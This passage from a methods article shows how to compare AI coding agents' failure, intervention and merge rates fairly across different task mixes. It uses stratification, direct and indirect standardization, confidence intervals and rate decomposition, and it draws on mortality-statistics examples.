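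Experts supplied the times for 29% of METR's tasks because measured times were missing or unreliable. The link between human time and difficulty may also be weak outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR analysis that found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work.

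OpenAI found that over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks across six months of work involved an intervention. This finding uses the same scale, but with estimated rather than measured times. An automated classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases.

The time groups are reasonable strata if the estimates depend only on the task. Someone who sees the agent struggle may overestimate the task's length. The restriction to successful tasks is a bigger problem for comparing agents, because success is itself a result of the run. Suppose two agents each receive 100 tasks and complete 40 without help. People rescue another 50 of the first agent's tasks, while the second agent's other 60 fail and can't be rescued. The first agent needed intervention in 56% of its successes and the second in none, but the first completed more than twice as many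 tasks. Comparisons between agents should use all the tasks in the stratum as the denominator.

### Ratings and other agents' results

People can also rate difficulty directly. They should see only the original request and the state of the project at the time, since someone who knows that the agent failed may conclude that the task was hard. Such ratings don't depend on the agent's performance, but raters may still overlook what makes a task difficult for agents.

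SWE-bench Verified comes with ratings of this kind, which estimate how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code would need. Mehtiyev and Assunção identified 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although annotators had rated all 12 at under an hour and four of them at under 15 minutes. Each needed a change of at most ten lines in a single file. In ten of the 12, the best agents misjudged where or how broadly to make the change, usually by treating a symptom instead of its cause. Sorting tasks by rating or by the size of the correct fix would not have shown that these were hard for agents.

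Grouping tasks by how other agents performed on them avoids relying on human judgement. If several agents have attempted the same tasks, the analyst can treat a task that few of them solved as hard. Nguyen and Fithian use a refinement of this called item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each agent's ability together from the record of successes and failures. The analyst should not base the difficulty groups only on results from the agents being compared, or a task could count as hard merely because one of them failed it.

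This approach works well on benchmarks, where agents attempt the same tasks. In ordinary use, two agents rarely do the same task, so the analyst has to rely on task type, estimated time or ratings.

### How fine to make the strata

Tasks in a coarse stratum can still differ widely in difficulty. Suppose two equally reliable agents, A and B, both work in a stratum of tasks that would take a person more than an hour. Each fails on 10% of the shorter tasks and 50% of the longer ones. If shorter tasks make up 80% of A's work in the stratum and 40% of B's, A will fail 18% of the time and B 34%. Splitting the stratum into shorter and longer tasks removes this false difference.

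But splitting tasks repeatedly soon leaves too few in each group. Nine task types, four lengths and five programming languages make 180 groups, so an agent with 1,000 tasks would have fewer than six in each on average. With a 5% failure rate, it would have no failures in most of them. Even splitting by the nine task types alone can leave too few. In Pinna and colleagues' data, Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation, 92.3%, but this was apparently 12 of only 13 pull requests. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly 100% (our calculations).

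Ten attempts at one hard task give less information than one attempt at each of ten hard tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In METR's data, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent.

When many features matter, the analyst can combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a task with those features went to B rather than A. Grouping tasks with similar scores makes the agents' workloads similar on all the features at once, without a separate stratum for each combination. In a study of treatments for heart disease, five such groups were enough to balance 74 patient characteristics. The score can only balance recorded features, so it doesn't help if users choose an agent based on something missing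 from the data.

The right number of groups depends on the dataset. Before looking at the failures, the analyst can start with the features most likely to affect difficulty and merge neighbouring groups that are too small. The analyst can then repeat the comparison with narrower groups. If the gap between the agents keeps shrinking, the broader groups probably combined tasks of different difficulty. If the gap varies without a clear trend, there may be too few tasks to justify the narrower groups.

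### When one agent has no tasks in a stratum

Overlap means that every agent compared has some exposure in every stratum used. Claude Code had no pull requests for continuous integration, the automated building and testing of code, in Pinna and colleagues' data, so the data contain no direct evidence of how it compares with other agents on that work. If an agent has tasks in a stratum but no failures, its record does provide evidence. Zero failures in 40 tasks, for instance, is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

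When only one agent has done tasks in a stratum, the analyst can report that agent's rate and limit the comparison to the strata both agents share. The claim should then be limited too, for example to "A fails less often than B on tasks under four hours", and should give the share of each agent's work that the comparison covers. Merging the unshared stratum with a neighbouring one makes a comparison possible, but it brings back the difference in difficulty that the split was meant to remove. A statistical model can also estimate the missing rate from the agent's other results, but this assumes that the pattern in those results continues into work the agent has never done.

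Sometimes a gap in the record is too small to affect the ranking. Suppose A has no record on 5% of the work a company wants done. On the other 95%, A fails 8% of the time and B fails 12%. B also fails on 20% of the tasks A has never tried, so its overall failure rate would be 12.4%. A's would be between 7.6% and 12.6%, depending on how it did on the untried tasks. A would be the worse choice only if it failed on more than 96% of them.

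## Direct standardization: two agents on one task mix

Comparing agents within strata gives one result per stratum, but someone choosing between two agents usually wants a single figure for each. Direct standardization provides these figures by applying both agents' stratum rates to the same standard task mix, which the analyst chooses. Each agent's directly standardized rate is the rate it would have on that mix if its stratum rates stayed the same.

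### How the method works for death rates

In *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)*, a guide from the US National Center for Health Statistics, Curtin and Klein date the method to 1841. Around then, observers noticed that a community's crude death rate could exceed the national one even when its rate at every age was lower. Curtin and Klein illustrate this with two invented communities of 10,000 people each. The table gives the rates in deaths per 1,000 people.

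| Age | Older community, people | Rate | Younger community, people | Rate | Standard population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–34 | 1,000 | 20 | 6,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 35–64 | 3,000 | 40 | 3,000 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 65 and over | 6,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 70 | 4,000 |
| Crude rate | | 50 | | 40 | |
| Standardized rate | | 42 | | 52 | |

To standardize the older community's rate, the analyst multiplies its death rate in each age group by the number of people in that group in the standard population. This gives 60, 120 and 240 deaths, a total of 420 among 10,000 people, or 42 per 1,000. The same steps give 52 per 1,000 for the younger community, so the standardized rates rank the communities in the same order as their death rates in every age group.

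For agents, let *s*ⱼ be the share of the standard mix in stratum *j*, and *r*ⱼ an agent's failure rate in that stratum. The directly standardized rate is

Σ *s*ⱼ × *r*ⱼ

The crude rate is the same sum, weighted by the agent's own shares instead of the standard ones. Computing the standardized rate requires a usable rate for the agent in every stratum of the standard mix, which is why overlap matters.

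### Agents A and B

Agents A and B from the example of Simpson's paradox did 1,000 tasks each. Of the 2,000 tasks together, 60% were routine and 40% were hard. On this pooled mix, their intervention rates are

A: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 40% = 18.4%

B: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%

After standardization, B has the lower rate, as it does in each stratum, although its crude rate was nearly three times A's. Either agent's own task mix could also serve as the standard.

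| Standard mix | Share of hard tasks | A | B | Difference, points | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own mix | 10% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 2.8 | 1.58 |
| Pooled mix | 40% | 18.4% | 13.2% | 5.2 | 1.39 |
| B's own mix | 70% | 29.2% | 21.6% | 7.6 | 1.35 |

B is better on every mix, but its advantage varies. It needs 37% fewer interventions than A on A's mix and 26% fewer on B's. Anyone who quotes such a figure should therefore name the standard mix.

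The ratio of the standardized rates falls toward 1.33 as the share of hard tasks grows, because A's rate is twice B's on routine tasks but only 1.33 times B's on hard ones. The biostatisticians Keiding and Clayton distinguish such a ratio of averages from an average of ratios. Averaging the two stratum ratios with the pooled weights would give 1.73 instead of 1.39. The ratio of the standardized rates is lower because most interventions happen on hard tasks, where the agents' rates are proportionally closer.

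Official death rates show a similar effect. The ratio of Black to white mortality in the United States was 1.6 using a standard population from 1940 and 1.4 using one from 2000. The newer standard gives more weight to older people, whose death rates differ less between the two groups.

### Choosing the standard mix

For someone buying an agent, the most useful standard is the mix of work they plan to give it. If a quarter of that work is hard, A would need intervention on 13% of tasks and B on 9%. With this standard, the adjusted rates are also forecasts, so Curtin and Klein are too strict here when they stress that the absolute value of an adjusted rate has no intrinsic meaning and is useful only for comparison. The forecasts depend on the stratum rates carrying over to the new work. If users had given A only the easier of their hard tasks, its measured rate on hard tasks would be too low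 for a deployment that included all of them.

The pooled mix is a reasonable choice when nobody has a particular deployment in mind. Curtin and Klein call a standard built from the data under comparison an internal standard. Such a standard has some statistical advantages, but the results cannot be compared directly with those of a study that used another standard. The pooled mix also changes whenever the set of agents changes. If a third agent joined the comparison with 1,000 hard tasks, the pooled share of hard tasks would rise from 40% to 60%, and A's adjusted rate would rise from 18.4% to 25.6%, even though there was no new information about A.

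A fixed public mix avoids this problem. America's National Center for Health Statistics used the 1940 age distribution for more than 50 years, and several states adopted the same standard, so their adjusted rates were comparable. It switched to the 2000 population starting with deaths in 1999. For coding agents, an equivalent would be a published mix of task types or lengths that any company could apply to its own records. Such a mix would become outdated as people delegated different work, and rates adjusted to the old mix would not be comparable with rates adjusted to its replacement.

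Curtin and Klein advise choosing a standard that resembles the populations being compared. They also say that if two standards lead to different comparisons, the analyst should compare the age groups separately instead of standardizing. In their examples, the stratum rates cross. In 1960, white men under 40 had lower death rates in American metropolitan counties than elsewhere, while older men had higher ones. In another example, cancer death rates were falling among younger people and rising among older ones, so the overall trend depended on the age of the standard population.

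The same can happen with agents. Suppose agent C fails on 1% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones, while D fails on 5% and 30%.

| Share of hard tasks in the standard mix | C | D | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% | 10.0% | C |
| 40% | 16.6% | 15.0% | D |

The two agents have equal standardized rates when about 29% of tasks are hard, so anyone free to choose the standard could make either agent look better. Curtin and Klein's advice to report only the stratum rates is sound for general claims about which agent is more reliable. A buyer who must pick one agent for a known mix can still use the standardized rates. Publishing the 29% figure with those rates would let other buyers see whether their own share of hard tasks is above or below it.

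### The cost in precision

An adjusted rate may depend heavily on strata in which the agent has done little work, which makes it less precise. Suppose that each task either needs an intervention or does not, that tasks are independent, and that the agent did *n*ⱼ tasks in stratum *j*. The variance of the standardized rate is then

Σ *s*ⱼ² × *r*ⱼ(1 − *r*ⱼ) / *n*ⱼ

and the standard error is its square root. For A on the pooled mix, routine tasks contribute 0.6² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 900, or about 0.000015. Hard tasks contribute 0.4² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 100, or 0.000384. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 for A's crude rate. A's 100 hard tasks made up 10% of its work but now carry 40% of the weight, and they account for 96% of the variance.

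B's standard error falls from about 1.3 points to 0.8, because the pooled mix gives hard tasks less weight than B's own mix did. The adjusted difference between the agents is 5.2 points. Its variance is the sum of the two agents' variances, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 9.5 points. B is therefore probably better, but its advantage could be trivial or large.

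The difference needs its own interval. The 95% interval for A's rate is 14.5% to 22.3%, and the one for B's rate is 11.5% to 14.9%. These overlap slightly, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Giving A another 300 hard tasks would reduce its standard error from about 2.0 points to 1.1, but giving it ten times as many routine tasks would leave the standard error at about 2.0.

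Repeated attempts at the same task, or many tasks from the same project, would make the true uncertainty larger than these intervals suggest.

### When failures are rare

The variance formula works badly when a heavily weighted stratum has few or no failures. Suppose an agent fails on 3 of 900 routine tasks and none of 20 hard ones, and hard tasks have 40% of the weight in the pooled mix. Its adjusted rate is 0.2%, and the formula gives a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.4%. The hard tasks add nothing to the variance because the agent had no failures on them, but one failure in those 20 tasks would have raised the adjusted rate by 2 percentage points.

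Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, offer a remedy based on the gamma distribution. Let *w*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ, which is the amount that one failure in stratum *j* adds to the adjusted rate. The adjusted rate is then *y* = Σ *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ is the number of failures, and its estimated variance is *v* = Σ *w*ⱼ²*d*ⱼ. If *w*ₘ is the largest of the *w*ⱼ, the limits of the 95% interval are

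lower: (*v* / 2*y*) × χ²(0.025; 2*y*² / *v*)

upper: ((*v* + *w*ₘ²) / 2(*y* + *w*ₘ)) × χ²(0.975; 2(*y* + *w*ₘ)² / (*v* + *w*ₘ²))

where χ²(*p*; *k*) is the value that a chi-squared variable with *k* degrees of freedom stays below with probability *p*. Most statistics programs can calculate it. The upper limit allows for one more failure in the stratum where a failure would matter most. For the agent with three failures, the interval runs from 0.04% to about 7.5%, which better reflects how little anyone knows about its performance on hard tasks.

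One of Fay and Feuer's examples compares rates of Down's syndrome among first, second and later children born in Michigan from 1950 to 1964, adjusting for the mother's age. Mothers under 20 accounted for 11% of all births but only 327 of the 442,811 births of fifth or later children, and none of those 327 babies had the condition. The adjusted rate for fifth or later children was 75.5 per 100,000 births. A single case among the 327 would have raised it to about 110. Two older methods gave an upper limit of about 84, while the gamma interval extended to 188.

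In a simulation based on these data, the older methods' upper limits fell below the true rate 16% and 20% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5% or less, while the gamma limit never fell below it. This group had 740 cases, far more than the 25 that Curtin and Klein suggest as a very rough minimum for adjusting a rate. An analyst should therefore check the failures and exposure behind each large weight as well as the total number of failures.

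The gamma interval tends to be too wide. In the main simulations it was on average 10% and 12% wider than the two older intervals, which seems a small drawback for an interval that rarely misses the true rate. *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, by Tiwari, Clegg and Zou, proposes a more efficient version and an interval for the ratio of two adjusted rates.

The gamma method treats failures as Poisson counts, which suits rare failures and events that can happen repeatedly, such as crashes. If each task counts at most once, the earlier formula is more accurate for a stratum like A's hard tasks, where 40% need an intervention. If an agent has too few tasks in its strata even for the gamma method to be useful, an observed-to-expected ratio may work better, because it doesn't need the agent's own rate in each stratum.

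### Splitting the gap between two crude rates

B's crude rate is 14.0 points above A's. In 1955 the demographer Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a gap into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates. The part due to the mix is calculated by multiplying the difference in each stratum's share by the average of the two agents' rates in that stratum, and the part due to the rates by multiplying the difference in each stratum's rate by the average of their shares.

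| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Total, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix (B's share minus A's, times average rate) | −0.6 × 3% | +0.6 × 35% | +19.2 |
| Rates (B's rate minus A's, times average share) | −2% × 0.6 | −10% × 0.4 | −5.2 |
| Crude gap | | | +14.0 |

If the two agents had been equally reliable in each stratum, at the average of their rates, B's harder workload would have put its crude rate 19.2 points above A's. B's better performance reduced that gap by 5.2 points. This reduction is the adjusted difference on the pooled mix with its sign reversed, because the agents did the same number of tasks and the pooled mix is therefore the same as the average of their two mixes. If B had done 5,000 tasks, the pooled mix would have moved toward B's, while Kitagawa's average would have stayed at 40% hard.

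The calculation in the earlier discussion of Simpson's paradox split the same gap into 16.8 points from the mix and −2.8 from performance. It weighted the difference in mix by B's rates and the difference in rates by A's mix. Using A's rates and B's mix instead gives 21.6 and −7.6. Kitagawa's figures are halfway between the two results.

Some analysts use one group as the baseline for both parts. With A as the baseline, the mix accounts for 21.6 points and the rates for −2.8, which together exceed the actual gap by 4.8 points. These analysts call the discrepancy an interaction. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a US Census Bureau manual, argues that it arises only from an arbitrary choice of baseline. He uses the example of the American birth rate, which fell by 3.536 per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the baseline, changes in birth rates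 within each age and sex group explain 2.940 of the fall and changes in the population's make-up explain 0.620, which together are slightly more than the actual fall. Using the average of the two years as the baseline gives 2.928 and 0.608, which add up exactly.

Das Gupta quotes Kitagawa's reason for using the average, which is that rates and composition were both changing throughout the period, so the average composition is a natural set of weights. This argument works less well for two agents, since neither turned into the other, but the average still gives an answer that doesn't depend on which agent comes first. The interaction also has a real source here, because B's advantage is larger on hard tasks and B does more of them. Reporting the two alternative splits next to Kitagawa's would show how much the result depends on the convention.

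Das Gupta warns that the parts of a decomposition are not necessarily causes. In 1960, the death rate among American newborns was 8.91 per 1,000 higher for non-white babies than for white babies. Of that difference, his method attributes 10.19 to birth weight, 0.22 to the mother's age and −1.50 to death rates within groups of the same birth weight and mother's age. The negative figure does not mean that non-white babies were otherwise healthier, because comparing babies of equal birth weight can mislead here, as it did with smoking.

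### Reweighting individual tasks

An analyst with a record of each task can also calculate the adjusted rate by weighting each task by its stratum's share of the standard mix divided by that stratum's share of the agent's own work. For A on the pooled mix, each routine task gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and each hard task gets 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The 36 interventions on routine tasks then count as 24 and the 40 on hard tasks count as 160, for a total of 184 per 1,000 weighted tasks, or 18.4%, the same as before.

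For B, the weights are 2 for routine tasks and about 0.57 for hard ones. Its 6 routine and 210 hard interventions count as 12 and 120, which gives a rate of 13.2%. The two methods always agree, because multiplying a stratum's failures by the standard share, then dividing by the agent's share and its total number of tasks, gives the stratum's rate times the standard share.

The same weights can also adjust the average cost of a task or the average minutes of human work it needed. Large weights show which tasks the result depends on. With a weight of 4, each of A's hard tasks counts as four, so a few mistaken records among them could noticeably change A's adjusted rate.

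### Five coding agents on one mix

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) contains enough detail to apply the method to real agents. Rahman and colleagues used the same collection of 33,596 pull requests as Yu and colleagues and calculated the share of each agent's requests that maintainers merged for each type of task. They excluded two rare types, which left ten types and 33,549 requests.

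They also reported an overall average for each agent, which we found from their figures to be the simple mean of its rates across the task types. This average is directly standardized to a mix in which every type has the same share, so performance improvements (1% of the actual requests) count as much as new features (43%). The table compares this average with the crude rate and with the rate on the pooled mix of all five agents. We calculated the crude and pooled figures from published rates already rounded to whole percentages.

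| Agent | Pull requests | Crude merge rate | Pooled mix | Equal shares, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,787 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Cursor | 1,532 | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 59% | 66% |
| Devin | 4,818 | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Copilot | 4,953 | 43% | 43% | 45% |

Adjusting to the pooled task mix changes no agent's rate by more than about half a point. Codex made 65% of the requests, so it dominates the pooled mix, but using Copilot's mix instead would hardly change the comparison between the two. By Kitagawa's method, the difference in task mix explains almost none of the 40-point gap between them. No other mix of these task types could reverse their order, because Codex's lowest rate (68%, for performance improvements) is higher than Copilot's highest (63%, for continuous integration). The gap is not necessarily due to the agents, since tasks of the same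 type may still differ in difficulty and projects differ in how readily they merge work.

Using equal shares substantially changes only Claude Code's rate, which rises by about 7 points and nearly matches Cursor's. Claude Code had no requests to change code style, so its average covers nine task types. Four of these had between three and eight requests each. Together, those 22 requests make up less than 5% of Claude Code's work but carry 44% of the weight. By our calculation, the standard error of its rate is 2.6 points with the pooled mix and 4.9 with equal shares, and the 22 requests account for more than four-fifths of the variance in the equal-share average. The pooled mix gives a better idea of how Claude Code would do on typical work.

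### How the selection of pull requests changes the rates

Which pull requests are counted matters far more here than which task mix is used. Rahman and colleagues divided merged requests by all submitted ones, so a request that was still open counted as not accepted. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection but left out open requests. The last column of the table uses the narrower selection of Pinna and colleagues, who also required each request to have a review or comment.

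| Agent | All submitted | Closed | Closed, reviewed and permissively licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 86% | 78% |
| Cursor | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 71% | 72% |
| Devin | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Copilot | 43% | 55% | 68% |

Copilot's rate varies by 25 points across these selections. Devin is 11 points ahead of Copilot among all submitted requests, level with it among closed ones, and 6 points behind in the third column.

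Removing open requests helps Copilot most because 22% of its requests were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's (our calculation from the two studies' counts). The dataset's first Devin requests date from December 2024 and its first Copilot requests from May 2025. Collection ended at the start of August 2025, so maintainers had less time to deal with Copilot's requests. Devin can also close its own requests after a week without activity. Nakashima and colleagues read a random sample of 109 rejected requests from each agent and found that inactivity explained 32% of Devin's rejections and at most 4% of any other agent's. An abandoned Devin request is therefore likely to count as a rejection, while an abandoned Copilot request may stay open and be excluded from the calculation.

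Requiring a review causes a different problem. Whether a request attracts comments depends partly on the agent's work, so the rule selects requests on something that happened after the agent began. Rahman and colleagues found that 98% of Codex's requests had no review comments, so Pinna and colleagues, who required a review, kept only 9% of Codex's requests, compared with 44% of Copilot's (our calculation). The rule does have a sensible purpose, since a merge that nobody discussed is weak evidence of the code's quality.

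Stratifying by task type does not remove these effects, because the selection changes the rates within each stratum. For pull requests that add or change tests, maintainers merged 84% of Codex's submissions and 50% of Devin's. Among the requests that Pinna and colleagues kept, the figures were 60% and 65%. No choice of standard mix can resolve that disagreement. A fairer rule would include every request submitted up to a fixed date and record whether maintainers had merged it within, say, 30 days. That would give every request the same time to be merged and treat abandoned requests alike, whether or not the agent closed them. It would still count requests that developers opened as experiments and never meant to merge. Nakashima and colleagues identified about 3% of the agents' rejected requests as experiments of this kind, but the true share may be higher, since 69% of those rejections came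 with no explanation.

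## Indirect standardization: observed failures against expected failures

An agent in use for only a few weeks may have too few failures to provide the stratum rates that direct standardization needs. Indirect standardization instead takes these rates from a larger reference group, such as all of a company's agents or the people who used to do the work. The analyst calculates how many failures the reference group would have had on the agent's tasks, then compares this with the agent's actual number of failures.

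Let *n*ⱼ be the number of tasks the agent did in stratum *j*, and *q*ⱼ the reference group's failure rate there. The expected count is

*E* = Σ *n*ⱼ × *q*ⱼ

and the observed-to-expected ratio is *O* / *E*, where *O* is the agent's total number of failures. A ratio below 1 means that the agent failed less often than the reference group would have on the same tasks. Epidemiologists call this the standardized mortality ratio when the events are deaths and, as the New Mexico Department of Health notes, the standardized morbidity ratio when they are not.

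The invented agent in the previous section failed on 3 of 900 routine tasks and none of 20 hard ones. If the reference group fails on 2% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, its expected number of failures on the same tasks is 900 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.20 = 22. The ratio of observed to expected failures is 3 / 22, or about 0.14, so the agent had about a seventh as many failures as expected from the reference group.

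The overlap condition is easier to meet here than in direct standardization. The reference group needs enough tasks in every stratum where the agent has tasks, but the agent can have few or no tasks in any given stratum.

### An exact interval, with or without failures

Three failures could easily have been one or six, so the ratio needs an interval. Liddell (1984), in *Simple exact analysis of the standardised mortality ratio*, derives exact limits from a link between the Poisson and chi-squared distributions. With χ² defined as it was for the gamma interval, the 95% limits are

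lower: χ²(0.025; 2*O*) / 2*E*

upper: χ²(0.975; 2*O* + 2) / 2*E*

For the agent with three failures, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.40. Its upper limit is about three times the estimate, whereas the upper limit for the agent's directly standardized rate was more than 35 times that rate's own estimate. The ratio is more precise because it depends less on the hard tasks, which contribute only 4 of the 22 expected failures. It is good evidence that the agent does well on its present work, but almost no evidence of how it does on hard tasks.

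If an agent has no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 3.69 / *E*, because a Poisson count with a mean of 3.69 is zero 2.5% of the time. Having no failures therefore shows that an agent is better than the reference group only if the expected count is above 3.69. At the reference rates used here, that requires at least 185 routine tasks or 19 hard ones. An agent with no failures in 100 routine tasks has an expected count of 2 and an upper limit of 1.84, so it could still be much worse than the reference group.

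Liddell treats the expected count as free of error, which is reasonable when the reference rates come from a whole country's deaths. If they come from a few hundred tasks, the interval will be too narrow. Statistical software may use an approximation for larger counts. The *calculate_ISRatio* function in PHEindicatormethods, a public health statistics package, uses the exact method for fewer than ten events and Byar's approximation for ten or more.

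### The agent's own mix as the standard

The ratio can also be written in terms of the agent's own stratum rates *r*ⱼ, even when those are too uncertain to use individually:

*O* / *E* = Σ *n*ⱼ*r*ⱼ / Σ *n*ⱼ*q*ⱼ

Dividing observed and expected failures by the agent's total number of tasks gives two rates. The first is the agent's crude failure rate, which is also its directly standardized rate on its own task mix. The second is the reference group's directly standardized rate on that mix. Indirect standardization is therefore direct standardization with the agent's task mix as the standard.

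For agents A and B, indirect standardization gives the same ratio as comparing their rates on A's mix. On that mix, A's rate was 7.6% and B's was 4.8%, a ratio of 1.58. With B as the reference group, A's expected count is 900 × 2% + 100 × 30% = 48, and dividing A's 76 observed interventions by 48 also gives 1.58.

The ratio therefore measures how an agent does on the work it has now. It may be a poor guide for a buyer who plans to give the agent a different mix of tasks, since the agent's advantage could lie mostly in tasks the buyer rarely has. The next section applies the same arithmetic to Waymo's driverless taxis, with human drivers as the reference group.

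### Why two ratios should not be ranked

Suppose two new agents, C and D, both fail on 4% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. They are equally reliable, but C does mostly routine tasks and D mostly hard ones. The reference group again fails on 2% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 900 | 100 |
| Hard tasks | 100 | 900 |
| Observed failures | 36 + 20 = 56 | 4 + 180 = 184 |
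| Expected failures | 18 + 20 = 38 | 2 + 180 = 182 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.47 | 1.01 |

C appears to be nearly 50% worse than D, even though both agents fail twice as often as the reference group on routine tasks and just as often as it on hard ones. Each agent's ratio is an average of its stratum ratios, weighted by its expected failures. Routine tasks account for 47% of C's expected failures but only 1% of D's, so C's ratio is about halfway between 1 and 2, and D's is close to 1.

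Each ratio is correct for its own agent. Replacing C with the reference group would prevent about a third of C's failures, and replacing D would prevent hardly any. But D's lower ratio does not show that D is the better agent. If C's failure rates fell to 3% on routine tasks and 19% on hard ones, C would be better than D at both, but its ratio would be 46 / 38 = 1.21, still higher than D's.

Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) give a similar example with two hospitals in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*. Both lose 3% of their urgent patients and 4% of the others, but their mortality ratios are 136 and 61 because one has mostly urgent patients and the other doesn't. (Hospital statisticians usually multiply the ratio by 100.) Pouw and colleagues conclude that such ratios are comparable only if the hospitals have the same case mix or there is no interaction between hospital and case mix.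 For agents, no interaction means that an agent's rate is the same multiple of the reference rate in every stratum. For example, an agent that fails twice as often as the reference group in every stratum has a ratio of 2 on any mix.

The choice of reference group also affects a ranking, because the reference rates determine the weights. A guide from ScotPHO, a Scottish public health body, ranked English districts using death rates from Afghanistan. Since Afghan rates were especially high for young children, districts with many children got large expected counts, and the ranking had little in common with the rankings from other methods.

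To compare C with D, the analyst can use one as the reference group for the other. At D's stratum rates, C would have had 56 failures, the same number it actually had. This method works only if D has enough tasks in each stratum to give reliable rates, but D's rate on routine tasks is based on four failures in 100 tasks.

### Hospital mortality ratios

Hospital statisticians have used and debated this method for decades. They want to adjust for age, diagnosis, other illnesses and several more characteristics, but no hospital treats patients with every combination of these. *Direct risk standardisation* found that each of 146 English hospitals had no patients in some combinations, so conventional direct standardization could not use them all. The usual solution is a regression model that uses national data to estimate each patient's risk of death. The sum of these risks across a hospital's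 patients is its expected number of deaths.

NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts, organizations that run one or more hospitals. It divides each trust's deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge by the number expected from national figures. In the year to March 2026, 11 trusts had more deaths than expected, 8 had fewer and 99 were within the expected range. NHS England describes a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that calls for further investigation, and warns that the gap between observed and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable deaths. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* calls it inappropriate to rank trusts by their ratios.

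The bias from ranking may be small when hospitals treat similar patients. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the 2009 mortality ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent patients. The actual shares ranged from 38% to 76%, but no ratio changed by more than 5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups with significantly high or low mortality.

Giving every hospital the average mix of comorbidities, the illnesses a patient has besides the main one, made more difference. Eight hospitals changed group, and one hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123, which moved it from 23rd place to 57th. Pouw and colleagues changed only one characteristic at a time, so the total effect of case mix could be larger. Task mixes may also differ more between agents than patient mixes do between general hospitals, since a company can use one agent only for documentation and another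 only for bug fixes.

### The constant risk fallacy

Case-mix adjustment assumes that a recorded risk factor carries the same risk at every hospital. If the risk differs, adjustment can make a comparison less fair than one based on crude rates. Following earlier work by Nicholl, Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) call this the constant risk fallacy in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* and describe two ways the assumption can fail.

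Indirect standardization can mislead when hospitals record the same factor differently. In one invented example, two hospitals treat identical groups of 7,000 patients, and each has 1,500 deaths. The first records comorbidities correctly, so its expected count is 1,500 and its ratio is 100. The second leaves many of them out, which makes its patients look healthier than they are, so its expected count falls to 743 and its ratio rises to 202. The crude comparison was fair, but the adjustment made the second hospital look twice as deadly as the first.

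A factor can also be linked to different risks of death at different hospitals, even if all of them record it accurately. Emergency patients are usually sicker than others, so a model predicts more deaths among them. But if a hospital admits many people with minor problems as emergencies, its expected number of deaths will be too high and its mortality ratio too low. In the four English hospitals that Mohammed and colleagues studied, the death rate was 46 per 1,000 for emergency patients whose stay began and ended on the same day and 107 per 1,000 for those who stayed longer. The hospital with the lowest mortality ratio had the highest share of same-day emergency patients in two of the three periods.

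Mohammed and colleagues suggest testing whether the relation between each risk factor and death differs by hospital. They found no significant difference for sex or deprivation, only a small one for age, and large ones for comorbidity and emergency admission. The differences for comorbidity shrank as the hospitals began to record more diagnoses, which supports the explanation that recording practices had caused them.

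The test alone cannot show why a factor has a different effect at one hospital. Staff there may record the factor differently, it may describe different patients, or the hospital may treat those patients unusually well or badly. Adjustment is misleading in the first two cases, but in the third the ratio correctly reflects the quality of care. Mohammed and colleagues say that no statistical method can separate these explanations, so the analyst has to investigate how each hospital admits patients and records their illnesses.

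### The defenders' reply

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman, who developed the English ratios, replied in *Monitoring mortality* (2009) that the size of the bias matters more than whether it can occur. They accept that poor recording affects the ratios but call the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. A later study, *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, cites a finding that leaving comorbidity out of the model changed the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts. Errors in recording comorbidity therefore probably had a modest effect on most trusts' ratios, although the effect on a particular trust could still be large.

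Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011) also defend the ratio as a screening tool in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*. They point to the Mid Staffordshire trust, which had a ratio of 127 for 2005–06. The trust put much of its effort into finding out whether poor recording explained the figure, but investigators later found that poor care had caused unnecessary deaths. In a comment posted with the article (BMJ, 2011), the researchers add that it makes no difference to screening whether a hospital's ratio is 118 or 122. They disclose that their unit received most of its funding from the company that publishes the ratios.

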